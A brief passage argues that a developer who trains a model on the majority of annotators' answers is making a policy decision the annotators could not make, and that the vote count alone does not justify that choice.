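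A developer who trains on the majority's answer therefore makes a decision that the annotators had no power to make. There may be good reasons for it, such as expertise, fairness or the need for one consistent policy, but the vote count alone isn't one.
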